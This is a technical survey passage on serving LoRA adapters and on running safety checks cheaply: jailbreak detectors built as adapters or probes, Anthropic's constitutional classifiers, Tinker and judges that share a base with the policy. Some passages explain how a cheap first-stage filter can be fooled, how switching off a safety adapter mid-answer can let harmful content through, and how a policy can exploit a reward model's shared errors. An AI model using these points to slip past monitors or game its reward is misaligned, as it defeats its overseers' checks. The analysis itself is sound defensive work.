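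A small average loss does not rule out a large loss on one adapter. A loss of 1.2 points across 35 adapters could mean that one lost 42 points and the rest lost nothing. The speed gain depends on how scarce memory is. The original adapters needed about 840 loads per run, and the compressed ones needed none. When Li and Voigt gave the GH200 enough memory for all the original adapters, throughput rose by a factor of 1.53 without any compression. With no loading needed, compression and new kernels together added 32%.

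EpiLoRA overlaps the adapter's computation with the base model's. The multiplication xW spends most of its time reading W, and it uses the adapter's result only when it writes its output. EpiLoRA therefore starts xA first, reads W while xA finishes, and adds the adapter's correction as it writes the result. For a single request on Hopper GPUs, this leaves the model 9 to 14% slower than with no adapter. With 32 adapters in use, batches were too large for this method, and EpiLoRA's other improvements gave it a lead of only 1 to 9% over vLLM. EpiLoRA would therefore help a lightly loaded server more than a busy cluster.

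PLoRA reduces traffic between the GPU and a large pool of memory. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, moving a rank-R adapter to the GPU transfers 2R × 4,096 numbers. Sending the input x to the memory device, applying the adapter there and returning the result transfers 2 × 4,096, which is R times fewer. The advantage shrinks as more requests use the same adapter and disappears at R requests, so PLoRA chooses where to compute according to the batch.

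PLoRA's speed is much less certain than that of the other three systems. Yu and colleagues calibrated their simulator on real hardware, but the 6.6-fold figure compares a simulation with a real run of S-LoRA, and the real run includes any software delays that the simulator leaves out. Much of the benefit also comes from how PLoRA handles the KV cache. In a simulated breakdown of one layer, moving the adapter arithmetic to the memory devices cut latency by about a third, and sharing the attention computation with them removed a further 65%.

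### Dropping an adapter partway through an answer

*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by switching off a request's adapter before the answer is complete. The adapter processes the whole prompt and usually the first few tokens of the answer, then the base model writes the rest alone. The KV cache built with the adapter remains, so the adapter still has some indirect influence.

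A small predictor for each adapter controls when the adapter is switched off. To train the predictor, the researchers stopped at various points in an answer and generated two endings, one with the adapter and one without. They labelled switching off at a point as risky if only the ending with the adapter was correct. The predictor learned to estimate this risk from the model's internal state.

LoRazor handled up to 3.02 times as many requests as vLLM on real H100 GPUs. Mean accuracy fell by 1.82 percentage points, a relative loss of 2.89%, across two small base models and four tasks: mathematics, database queries, medical questions and science questions. The largest loss on any task was 2.80 points. The speed test used 128 adapters, but these were copies of the four trained ones.

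LoRazor achieves most of its speedup without dropping any adapters. For each adapter, vLLM reserves enough GPU work units for the entire batch, even if the adapter serves only a few requests. With 256 requests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the number of adapters from 8 to 128 raised the decode step time from 22 to 49 milliseconds. LoRazor's other component reserves only about as many units as the adapters need. With every adapter left on, it multiplied throughput by 2.33 on the Llama model and 2.44 on Mistral 7B. Dropping adapters as well raised these factors to 2.56 and 3.02.

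The accuracy figures may not carry over to an adapter that teaches safe behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. Once the server switches the adapter off, the unadapted base model writes the rest of the answer. None of LoRazor's four tasks tests safety, so this risk is an inference from how it works. The effect could be small if the adapter has already led the model into a clear refusal. But an answer can begin harmlessly and reach the dangerous part after the adapter is off. The predictor would not necessarily prevent this, because its training labels record only whether the final answer was correct.

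For database queries on Mistral, accuracy was lower when the adapter wrote the first two tokens than when it wrote none. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the base had trouble completing what the adapter had started. They also state that LoRazor gives no guarantee for individual requests. An operator could leave safety adapters on throughout and still get most of the speedup from the component that reserves less GPU work.

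## Safety checks run as adapters on the generating model

A safety adapter can run as a separate check on a finished conversation instead of writing the answer. It returns a verdict, such as whether the user's prompt is a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's safety training. A reward adapter also judges finished text, so the resources needed to run several safety checks are a good guide to those needed to compute several reward scores.

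Adapters on one base model share its weights but don't automatically share its computation. Each ordinary LoRA adapter needs its own pass over the text, because it changes the keys and values from the first token onwards and so can't use the base model's KV cache. Five checks on a 2,000-token conversation therefore require 10,000 tokens of prefill, even though the base model has already processed the conversation. If the five checks run at the same time on the 7-billion-parameter example, their caches take up about 5 GB, compared with a total of 85 MB for the five rank-8 adapters.

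### LoRA-Guard

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança et al., 2024) presents a content-moderation adapter for devices such as phones, which have little room for a second model. To generate text, the system switches the adapter off and uses the chat model's normal output layer. To check text, it runs the same model with the adapter on and uses a small head that gives one score for whether the text is unsafe and one for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation or self-harm. As in Hydra-RLHF, switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

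The researchers trained rank-32 adapters on about 25,000 prompt-response pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset in which crowdworkers labelled harmful content. The table compares LoRA-Guard with Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate guard models, on held-out BeaverTails pairs. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks unsafe text above safe text across all cut-offs, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The last two columns use a cut-off of 0.5.

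| Guard | Added weights | AUPRC | Unsafe pairs caught | Safe pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.2 1B | 3 million | 0.94 | 85% | 16% |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.1 8B | 10 million | 0.95 | 88% | 15% |
| Head only, Llama 3.1 8B | 57,000 | 0.93 | 91% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.88 | 49% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.89 | 52% | 3% |

This comparison favours LoRA-Guard, because Elesedy and colleagues did not fine-tune Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails. A fairer comparison is with an earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard that had all its weights fine-tuned on that dataset. It wrongly flagged 10% of safe pairs and performed about as well as LoRA-Guard, which adds about 800 times fewer weights than a separate guard.

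LoRA-Guard did worse on unfamiliar text. On a set of prompts that OpenAI had collected and labelled, the 8-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 51% of the safe ones, compared with 17% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Elesedy and colleagues think the BeaverTails labels use a low threshold for calling text unsafe. A higher cut-off for flagging prompts would correct only part of this, because LoRA-Guard was also worse at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones, with an AUPRC of 0.86 against Llama Guard's 0.94.

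The head-only row shows that training the head without the adapter doubled the share of safe pairs wrongly flagged at the fixed cut-off, from 15% to 30%. Part of the increase comes from the cut-off, because the head alone flagged more pairs of both kinds, including slightly more of the unsafe ones. The AUPRC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. Some training is still necessary, because when the researchers just asked the 8-billion-parameter chat model whether each pair was harmful, it wrongly flagged 71% of the safe ones.

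LoRA-Guard saves memory but not computation. Checking a text with the adapter takes as much arithmetic as running a separate guard of the same size as the chat model. On a server with an 8-billion-parameter chat model, a separate 1-billion-parameter guard would need about an eighth as much arithmetic. Memory matters more on a phone with a 1-billion-parameter chat model, where the adapter takes 6 MB and a separate 1-billion-parameter guard would take 2 GB.

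### Activated LoRA

IBM's Activated LoRA avoids the second reading by leaving most of the text unadapted. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, append a short instruction to the conversation and apply the adapter only from that point on:

- key for a token before the instruction = xW
- key for a token in or after the instruction = x(W + AB)

The same rule applies to queries and values. In this kind of language model, a token's internal state depends only on that token and the ones before it. None of the tokens before the instruction uses the adapter, so their keys and values are identical to the base model's in every layer. The adapter can therefore reuse the base model's cache, and the reuse itself does not reduce accuracy.

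If each check adds 20 tokens, running five checks on the 2,000-token conversation with activated adapters takes 100 tokens of prefill instead of 10,000, and the extra cache shrinks from about 5 GB to about 50 MB. Attention computation falls by less because the new tokens still have to attend to the 2,000 cached ones. Five ordinary adapters with the same instructions would compare about 10.2 million pairs of tokens in each attention head, while five activated ones would compare about 0.2 million, a 50-fold reduction.

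If an activated adapter checks a prompt before the base model answers it, the base model can also reuse the cache that the check created for the prompt, but not the cache for the instruction or the verdict. If either has to stay in the conversation, the base model must process those tokens again, which takes little compute when a verdict is only a few tokens long.

Greenewald and colleagues timed the method on seven models of up to 14 billion parameters. The base model wrote a 256-token answer, and each adapter then wrote a 16-token evaluation. With 250-token prompts, the evaluation was roughly two to seven times as fast as with ordinary LoRA. With the longest prompts, it was more than 20 times as fast on most models, and the largest speedup was 35 times. The whole process sped up less, because generating the answer took the same time with both methods.

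Reusing cached blocks across adapters requires a small change to the serving program. vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks and labels each with a code computed from its tokens, all earlier tokens and the adapter's name, so one adapter normally can't use another's blocks. In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) left the adapter's name out of the code for blocks before the instruction. They tested models of 8 to 123 billion parameters. With 65,000-token prompts, the evaluation step finished up to 58 times as fast, and its first token arrived more than 100 times as fast.

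These gains depend on a busy server, where long prefills for ordinary adapters delay other requests too. They also require the base model's cache to still be in memory when the check begins. With long prompts and a high rate of requests, newer conversations overwrote older cache blocks and the speedup dropped. Both timing studies used adapters with random weights, so they provide no evidence about accuracy.

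Greenewald and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA and activated LoRA adapters on seven tasks with four base models. Ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 percentage points higher on average, a difference they found was not statistically significant. Activated LoRA led by 3.1 points on multiple-choice tasks but trailed by 5.4 points on free-text tasks, largely because of poor results on one Hindi task. Two of the multiple-choice tests had fewer than 20 questions, so individual results are very noisy. Still, a safety check usually returns a short verdict, which is closer to multiple choice than to free text.

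Greenewald and colleagues also trained checks for an 8-billion-parameter IBM Granite model. Activated LoRA matched ordinary LoRA at estimating how likely an answer was to be correct, and matched or beat it at judging whether the supplied documents could answer a question. Its jailbreak detector was slightly less accurate, at 92.5% compared with 94.3%. Greenewald and colleagues consider this difference very small, but the activated detector missed 13.7% of jailbreaks and the ordinary one 10.2%, so the activated detector let through about a third more. Judging from the published rates, about half of the 3,282 test prompts were jailbreaks, so the 3.5-point gap is about three times its standard error. Chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the gap, although a different training run might have given a different one.

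A loss of this kind makes sense because an activated adapter has to find a suspicious phrase in whatever form the base model stored it. An ordinary adapter can make the phrase easier to find later by changing how the model encodes it when it first appears. Greenewald and colleagues give this difference as the reason activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank. They used rank 32 for the Granite checks, which would take 67 MB instead of 17 MB on the 7-billion-parameter example. The extra 50 MB is small compared with the 1 GB of cache that each ordinary adapter needs for a 2,000-token conversation.

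### Probes and retrained layers

Anthropic has gone further by using the main model's internal states with little or no extra processing. Its first jailbreak filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), were separate models trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

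In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested two designs that use less compute on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The first is a linear probe, which works like a reward head but can take its input from an intermediate layer. The second is a retrained copy of the model's final layer, which takes its input from the original layers below. The researchers trained both on about 70,000 prompts, half of which were requests for help with biological weapons.

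A probe produces a score at every token, and the way it combines those scores makes a large difference. Suppose a 2,000-token prompt contains a 20-token dangerous passage that scores 0.9 per token, while every other token scores 0.1. The average is 0.108, barely above that of a harmless prompt. The better method keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

running score = 0.5 · current token's score + 0.5 · previous running score

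It then takes the running score's highest value, which here is almost 0.9. In the tests, a probe with the plain average did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The probe with the running average did better than a classifier that used 2% as much and worse than one that used 9%.

The retrained final layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance further. Anthropic did not publish how much compute its designs actually use, but Cunningham and colleagues give illustrative figures of 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. The retrained layer uses more partly because this design also adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt.

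On text like the training data, the classifiers with few retrained layers had much higher losses than fully trained ones that did equally well on the test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's features helped the partly retrained classifiers generalise to unfamiliar attacks. If so, developers who compare designs only on text like the training data may underrate those that need less compute.

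A cheap check can also decide which prompts need an expensive one. The average cost is then

total cost = first check + f · second check

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first check passes on. With a probe costing 0.1%, a second classifier as large as the main model, and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the main model's cost. In the tests, two-stage systems that started with the probe or the retrained layer cut the cost of the large classifier more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

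However, an attacker who fools the first check never faces the second. The test prompts included attacks that had worked on other Claude models, but none designed to defeat these probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a probe could be less robust than a separate classifier under direct attack, partly because it depends on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate. They tested classifiers only on prompts, not on answers.

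*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later two-stage Anthropic system that combines linear probes with separate classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no one found a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that obtains answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that worked on only seven would not have counted, so narrower attacks may still have succeeded. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, adds about 1% to compute costs. This is good evidence that probes are useful in a deployed defence, but the system also used separate classifiers, so the results don't show how well probes would work alone.

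### Several reward scores for one response

The same designs could score one response against several goals. The table estimates the extra work needed to compute five scores for a 2,000-token conversation with a 32-layer model, assuming the base model's states and cache are still available. The middle column counts tokens passed through the full network. A token that passes through only one layer counts as 1/32.

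| Design for each score | Extra tokens, five scores | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Full LoRA adapter | 10,000 | how every layer processes every token |
| Retrained final layer | about 310 | how the final layer processes every token |
| Activated adapter, 20 new tokens | 100 | how every layer processes the new tokens |
| Reward head | almost none | how the score weights finished features |

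How much a reward model gains from a full adapter over a head alone depends on what the base model already encodes. Elesedy and colleagues lost little ranking quality when they trained only a head to detect harm. When Yang and colleagues trained on general preferences, the reward model with a frozen base stopped improving with more data, while the one with LoRA kept improving. Chat models may already represent harmfulness clearly because of their safety training, whereas ordinary preferences mix many considerations that the base model is less likely to have learned to separate. A developer could therefore use a head for safety and a full adapter for general helpfulness, and score the same response with both.

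Activated adapters might offer much of a full adapter's flexibility with little more computation than a head, but the evidence for using them as reward models is indirect. Greenewald and colleagues trained theirs to write short verdicts, not to rank pairs of responses. A reward model has to separate responses of similar quality, so being unable to change how the base encodes the text could hurt its accuracy more than it hurts a jailbreak detector's. An ensemble would have another problem, because its members would all work from the same encoding of the response and might disagree less when they were wrong.

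Activated reward adapters also save less computation when an adapted policy wrote the response. The policy adapter changes the keys and values, so a reward adapter trained on the base model's cache can't reuse the policy's cache. The base model must first process the conversation with the policy adapter off. Five scores then require processing 2,100 tokens, about a fifth of what five full adapters would process, instead of a hundredth.

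Reinforcement learning often requires that extra pass anyway, to compute the KL penalty. If the reference model is the base with its adapter off, the same pass produces the cache that activated reward adapters need, and running five of these adapters would add only 100 tokens. This does not work if the reference is the base plus an earlier adapter, unless the developer trains the reward adapters to work with that combination.

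A two-stage design could also reduce the computation needed for best-of-n sampling. Suppose the base model writes 64 responses of 500 tokens each. Scoring them all with five full reward adapters would mean processing 160,000 tokens, not counting the prompt. If a reward head first selects the best eight, the adapters process only 20,000. Unlike with a two-stage jailbreak filter, the risk is that the first stage discards a good response by underrating it, since any bad response it overrates is still scored by the five adapters. The developer can estimate how often this happens by occasionally scoring all 64 responses with the full adapters and checking whether the response they score highest was among the eight.

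## Apple's on-device adapters and the Tinker training service

Several features on a phone can share one language model if each has its own adapter. Apple Intelligence uses this design for features such as rewriting text and summarising notifications, with a base model of about 3 billion parameters. *Introducing Apple's On Device and Server Foundation Models* (2024) describes the first version, in which a rank-16 adapter took tens of megabytes. The phone loaded an adapter when a feature needed it, kept it in memory for a while and then swapped it for another.

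Swapping adapters is harder on Apple's Neural Engine, the part of its chips that runs neural networks, because programs for it normally contain the weights as fixed constants, so changing any weight means recompiling the program. *Orion* (2026), an independent project, compiles only the base weights into the program and passes the adapter's matrices, A and B, as inputs, so the adapter can be changed without recompiling.

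### A compressed base and the adapters that repair it

At 16 bits per weight, Apple's base model would take about 6 GB. Apple trains it to work at 2 bits per weight, which cuts this to roughly 0.75 GB but lowers quality, because each weight can take only four values. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how a LoRA adapter recovers some of the lost quality. Apple freezes the compressed weights and trains the adapter on the same mixture of data as the base model, so the adapter learns to offset the compression errors.

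For its larger server model, Apple sets up the adapter before compression. It moves the strongest directions of each adapted weight matrix into the adapter and compresses only the remainder, which loses less because it is smaller in magnitude. The table gives scores before and after compression and repair.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU (general knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
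| On-device | 16 → 2 | 67.8 → 64.4 | 85.1 → 82.3 |
| Server | 16 → 3.6 | 80.0 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 90.2 |

The on-device model became eight times smaller and lost about three points on each test. These scores combine every step of the process, so they don't isolate how much the adapters recovered.

Feature adapters start from the recovery adapter's weights, according to an earlier Apple report with the same title (Gunter et al., 2024). Each feature adapter therefore contains its own copy of the repair as well as the new skill. Switching off the adapter in Hydra-RLHF restores the original model exactly, but switching off a feature adapter here would leave the compressed base unrepaired. RLHF on such a base would probably need the recovery adapter as part of its reference model.

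Compression also makes adapters large relative to the base. In 2025 Apple let outside developers train rank-32 adapters, which take about 160 MB each, or a fifth of the size of the compressed base. Merging them into the base to save space would work poorly, because rounding the merged weights would erase most of the adapters' small updates.

Apple's RLHF updated all the weights of the base model instead of using adapters, and it could run the reward model on a separate server. Apple's on-device adapters are therefore evidence that one base model can support many features, but not that reward adapters work well.

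### Adapters tied to one version of the base

An adapter corrects one particular set of weights. If an update changes a weight matrix from W to W + D, the layer's output with the old adapter becomes

x(W + D) + xAB = x(W + AB) + xD

The output is off by xD, and the input x has usually changed too, because the update altered earlier layers. The adapter may still work fairly well after a small update, but it may be useless after a new training run, even if the new base is better at the task.

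For example, suppose a reward head has two weights, 1 and −1, and the base represents a good response as (3, 1). The head scores this response 2. A retrained base might hold the same information in the opposite order, as (1, 3), and the old head would then wrongly score the response −2.

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page told developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit, since each version matched a particular base model. An app would then download only the adapter that fitted the user's phone. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Developers could also train a matching draft model, a small model that speeds up generation by proposing tokens for the main model to check. Without one, the adapter could not use this method.

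Apple has since ended the programme. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a 2026 thread on its developer forum, a developer asked for a toolkit for the next operating systems and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. In a second thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, Apple pointed developers to Core AI, a framework for running other models on its devices. An app can also change behaviour by switching its instructions, tools or model partway through a session, according to Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026).

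The replies give no reason, but the need to retrain for system updates was probably part of it, since Apple had already called the requirements "steep" on its developer page. The new line-up would also have added work. Apple now has two on-device language models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time, so a developer who wanted the same feature on both would have needed two adapters for every release. Apple still uses adapters itself, for example to edit images with its server-based image model.

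### Moving reward adapters to a new base

A team that trains reward adapters faces the same problem whenever it changes the base model. It can reuse its human labels, because they describe text and don't depend on the model's weights. But it has to retrain each adapter and recheck the adapter's accuracy and the scale of its scores. If the new scores are spread twice as widely, for instance, a KL penalty with the same β is half as strong relative to the reward. A team that uses an ensemble also has to recheck how much its members disagree, since that may have changed.

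Alternatively, the team can upgrade the policy and leave the reward adapters on the old base. Their scores for any given response then stay the same, but the team has to keep two bases in memory, which takes an extra 13.5 GB in the 7-billion-parameter example. The new policy may also write responses unlike any the team used to test the old reward model.

*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to move adapters to a new base model without the original training data. A language model wrote synthetic examples of the task from a few real ones, and a filter discarded those that looked unlike real data. The old base model, with its adapter, then served as the teacher for a new adapter on the new base model. In tests with Llama 2 and Gemma models, the new adapters generally matched or beat the old ones on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and code.

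A similar method could transfer a reward adapter by having the old one score new responses, but the new adapter would learn the old one's errors. The *Trans-LoRA* tests measured performance on tasks, where a stronger base model can make up for a flawed transfer. They don't show whether a transferred reward model would remain accurate against a policy trained to exploit it.

Retraining from scratch may be cheaper than the first training if the new base is better. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), describes Thinking Machines Lab's test of its new model, Inkling 2 Small, on an investment analysis task. The model needed 75 steps of reinforcement learning to match its predecessor's score after 200, and it finished with a higher score. The company reported this result itself, for one task only, and fewer steps do not necessarily mean a lower price.

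### How Tinker pools training runs

A base model can be shared during training as well as afterwards. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. InfoQ (2025) reported that users could switch base models by changing one string in their code. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters because the company believes they match full fine-tuning for many purposes, as it argued in *LoRA Without Regret*.

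The user's own program holds the data, the training loop and the rewards. It controls the service through four functions, which Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists:

- `sample` generates text with the current adapter.
- `forward_backward` runs examples through the model and computes the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses those gradients to update the adapter.
- `save_state` stores the training state.

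These are enough to build most training methods, as the AI safety group Redwood Research points out in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*. Redwood also explains that the service trains only adapters so that it can batch requests from different users.

The batching resembles S-LoRA's, with a backward pass added. In that pass, gradients flow through the shared weights, but the gradient for each user's A and B comes only from that user's examples, so one user's data cannot change another user's adapter. Full fine-tuning would make this kind of batching impossible, because every user would soon have a different W.

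According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood*, Tinker assigns each job to a group of machines that work in lockstep. In each cycle, the machines perform one round of gradient computation and one of updates for several adapters, which often belong to different users. A program that waits for its gradients before requesting the update may therefore miss a cycle, so sending both requests together is usually faster.

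Pooling can save a lot of memory. By the earlier rule of 16 bytes per trained weight, 100 users with rank-8 adapters on the 7-billion-parameter model need about 13 GB for their adapters and training records, plus 13.5 GB for the shared base. If each user fine-tuned a full model, the total would be about 10.8 TB. Neither figure includes activations, which pooling does not remove.

Moritz and Griggs, with the SkyRL team, describe a training engine called SkyRL tx that also uses this design. A database queues requests from different users, and each engine holds one base model with many adapters. An organisation could use such a system to pool training on its own machines.

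### Models and prices

Tinker started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. By October 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had added more than 20 others, and the models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They include the company's own *Inkling* (2026), which has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token.

Thinking Machines Lab has cut Tinker's prices since launch. As an example of what a small project costs, 智东西 reports that Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab says the fine-tuned model had about 15% less prediction error on unseen data than the original.

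Running a large model is a separate expense. Cloudflare's *Inkling 256K* lists prices of $3.74 per million input tokens and $9.36 per million output tokens. At the output rate, generating 10,000 responses of 500 tokens each would cost about $47, not counting the prompts. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds of thousands of responses, so generation may account for much of the total cost.

### Preference training and alignment research on Tinker

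Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning from Preferences* includes examples of RLHF and DPO. The RLHF example follows the usual three stages, and its reward model learns from pairs of responses labelled for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Unlike the reward models above, the ready-made preference model described in Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker_cookbook.preference* reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses between them using ordinary text generation. It does not need a reward head, so the adapter contains everything it has learned.

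Reinforcement learning still needs a number for each response. One way to get it is to compare every pair in a group and subtract each response's losses from its wins. Four responses make six pairs. If each response has 500 tokens, the preference model reads 6,000 tokens, three times as many as a reward model that scores each response once. With 16 responses there are 120 pairs, and the preference model reads 15 times as many tokens as the reward model. Comparisons avoid the problem of scores without a natural zero, but they can be inconsistent. For example, A may beat B and B may beat C, but C may beat A.

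The DPO example needs its own loss function:

loss = −log sigmoid( β · (change for chosen − change for rejected) )

The change for a response is log(π / π_ref), the same log ratio as in the KL penalty. Suppose that after training this is 5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the value suggested in Thinking Machines Lab's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the sigmoid's input is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Users can supply this loss themselves, so they can change it.

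Redwood Research, an early Tinker user, trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on tasks in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their operators. Redwood also sees a security benefit in Tinker's design, because researchers can train and test a model through the four functions without holding the base weights. A company with secret weights could therefore give fewer people direct access to them.

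### What operators have to check

Fine-tuning through an adapter can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes unintentionally. An operator who accepts adapters from other people therefore can't rely on the base model's safety and has to consider who trained the adapter, on what data, and how the adapted model behaves.

Apple's main control was requiring developers to get its permission before deploying adapters in an app, though they could train and test them freely. Apple also told developers to evaluate each adapter for safety, and applied its own filters to the model's inputs and outputs. These filters help because they are separate from the weights that the developer changes. For its own features, Apple also included safety examples in the adapters' training data.

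Tinker is more open. It had a waiting list at first, but anyone has been able to sign up since December 2025. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own their data and that the company will never train on it. Organisations can restrict access by project and role, and view an activity log. These measures protect customers, but they do not test whether the trained model is safe. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* notes that organisations could be responsible for the safety of the versions they fine-tune.

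Screening the training data would catch some misuse, but harmful behaviour can also come from the reward, which the user's own program computes. Users can also download their adapters and run them outside the service, where its filters don't apply. The operator therefore has the best chance to intervene before or during training.

Anyone who receives an adapter from elsewhere needs a record of its origin. At a minimum, the record should identify the exact base version, the training data and method, the scaling factor, any separate reward head and the tests the adapter passed. A checksum, a short code computed from the file, can show whether the adapter has been altered since those tests, but not whether it already had a harmful behaviour.

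### One evaluation for each pairing

The model that answers a user has the weights W + AB, where W is the base model's weights and AB is the adapter's update, so testing W alone does not establish how that model behaves. Neither does testing W with another adapter, or the same adapter on another base. Apple therefore told developers to evaluate every adapter on every model version.

An operator with 200 adapters and three supported base versions has 600 pairings to test, or 1,200 if it also runs each base at two levels of precision. The number grows much faster when adapters are combined. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size, even before anyone varies their weights. A personalised policy that mixes ten adapters in proportions chosen for each user can't be tested in every possible mix.

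A model that gives no harmful answers to 500 representative prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Running this test on 600 pairings takes 300,000 responses. If 30 of the pairings were unsafe and the test caught 90% of them, three would still reach users.

An operator can run a short automatic test on every pairing and reserve human red-teaming for adapters that handle risky subjects or reach many people. It can also refuse to combine adapters that it has only tested separately. For reward adapters, a fixed set of labelled pairs can serve as the short test, but the operator needs to add new pairs from the current policy regularly.

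## When the reward model and the policy inherit the same base

Testing an adapter requires a judge, which can be a reward model or a general language model that writes out its assessment. The judge that needs the fewest extra resources is often another adapter on the same base, and in Hydra-RLHF the reward model and the policy share weights. Such a judge may miss the policy's errors.

A reward model and a policy trained as adapters on the same base may inherit the same mistakes, so the reward model may give a high score to an answer that it would also have got wrong. It may also overrate text that resembles the base's own writing, even if the text is accurate. Because the two models start from the same weights, the reward model's quirks may pass into the policy through its scores. The evidence for these effects comes from separate experiments, most of which used related models rather than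 two adapters on one base.

### Errors in common

The T5 ensembles showed that reward models with the same pretraining overrate some of the same responses, but that experiment compared reward models only with one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared judges with the models they were judging. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so their similarity measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

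CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Suppose two models each put all their probability on one of two responses, and each picks the better response in 75% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 62.5% of pairs. If they actually agree on 85%, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or 0.6. Both models are then wrong on 17.5% of pairs, so the second repeats 70% of the first one's errors, compared with 25% if errors were independent.

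Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

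Across all the judges, the average correlation between similarity and the judge's score was 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. It remained significant for every judge. Shared errors would produce this remaining correlation, but so could a preference for similar style. None of the comparisons involved two adapters on one base, though such adapters would probably be at least as similar as two models from one family.

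In reinforcement learning, an error that the reward model shares with the policy does more damage than one it only fails to detect. Suppose a policy gives the right date in half of its responses and a popular wrong date in the other half. If the reward model has also learned the wrong date, the wrong responses score higher and training makes them more probable.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models, a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a judge built on a different base may be less independent than it seems.

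### A preference for familiar text

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on the judge's own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. They used two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, neither instruction-tuned beforehand.

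The preference leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average win rate both judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this relative excess over the two judges.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed a similar pattern. *Preference Leakage* calls the problem widespread, but both pairs with a large bias include Gemini, so the effect may depend on how distinctive the two writing styles are.

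The researchers then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Source of the student's training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
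| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker, so their distance from the student may not explain the whole drop.

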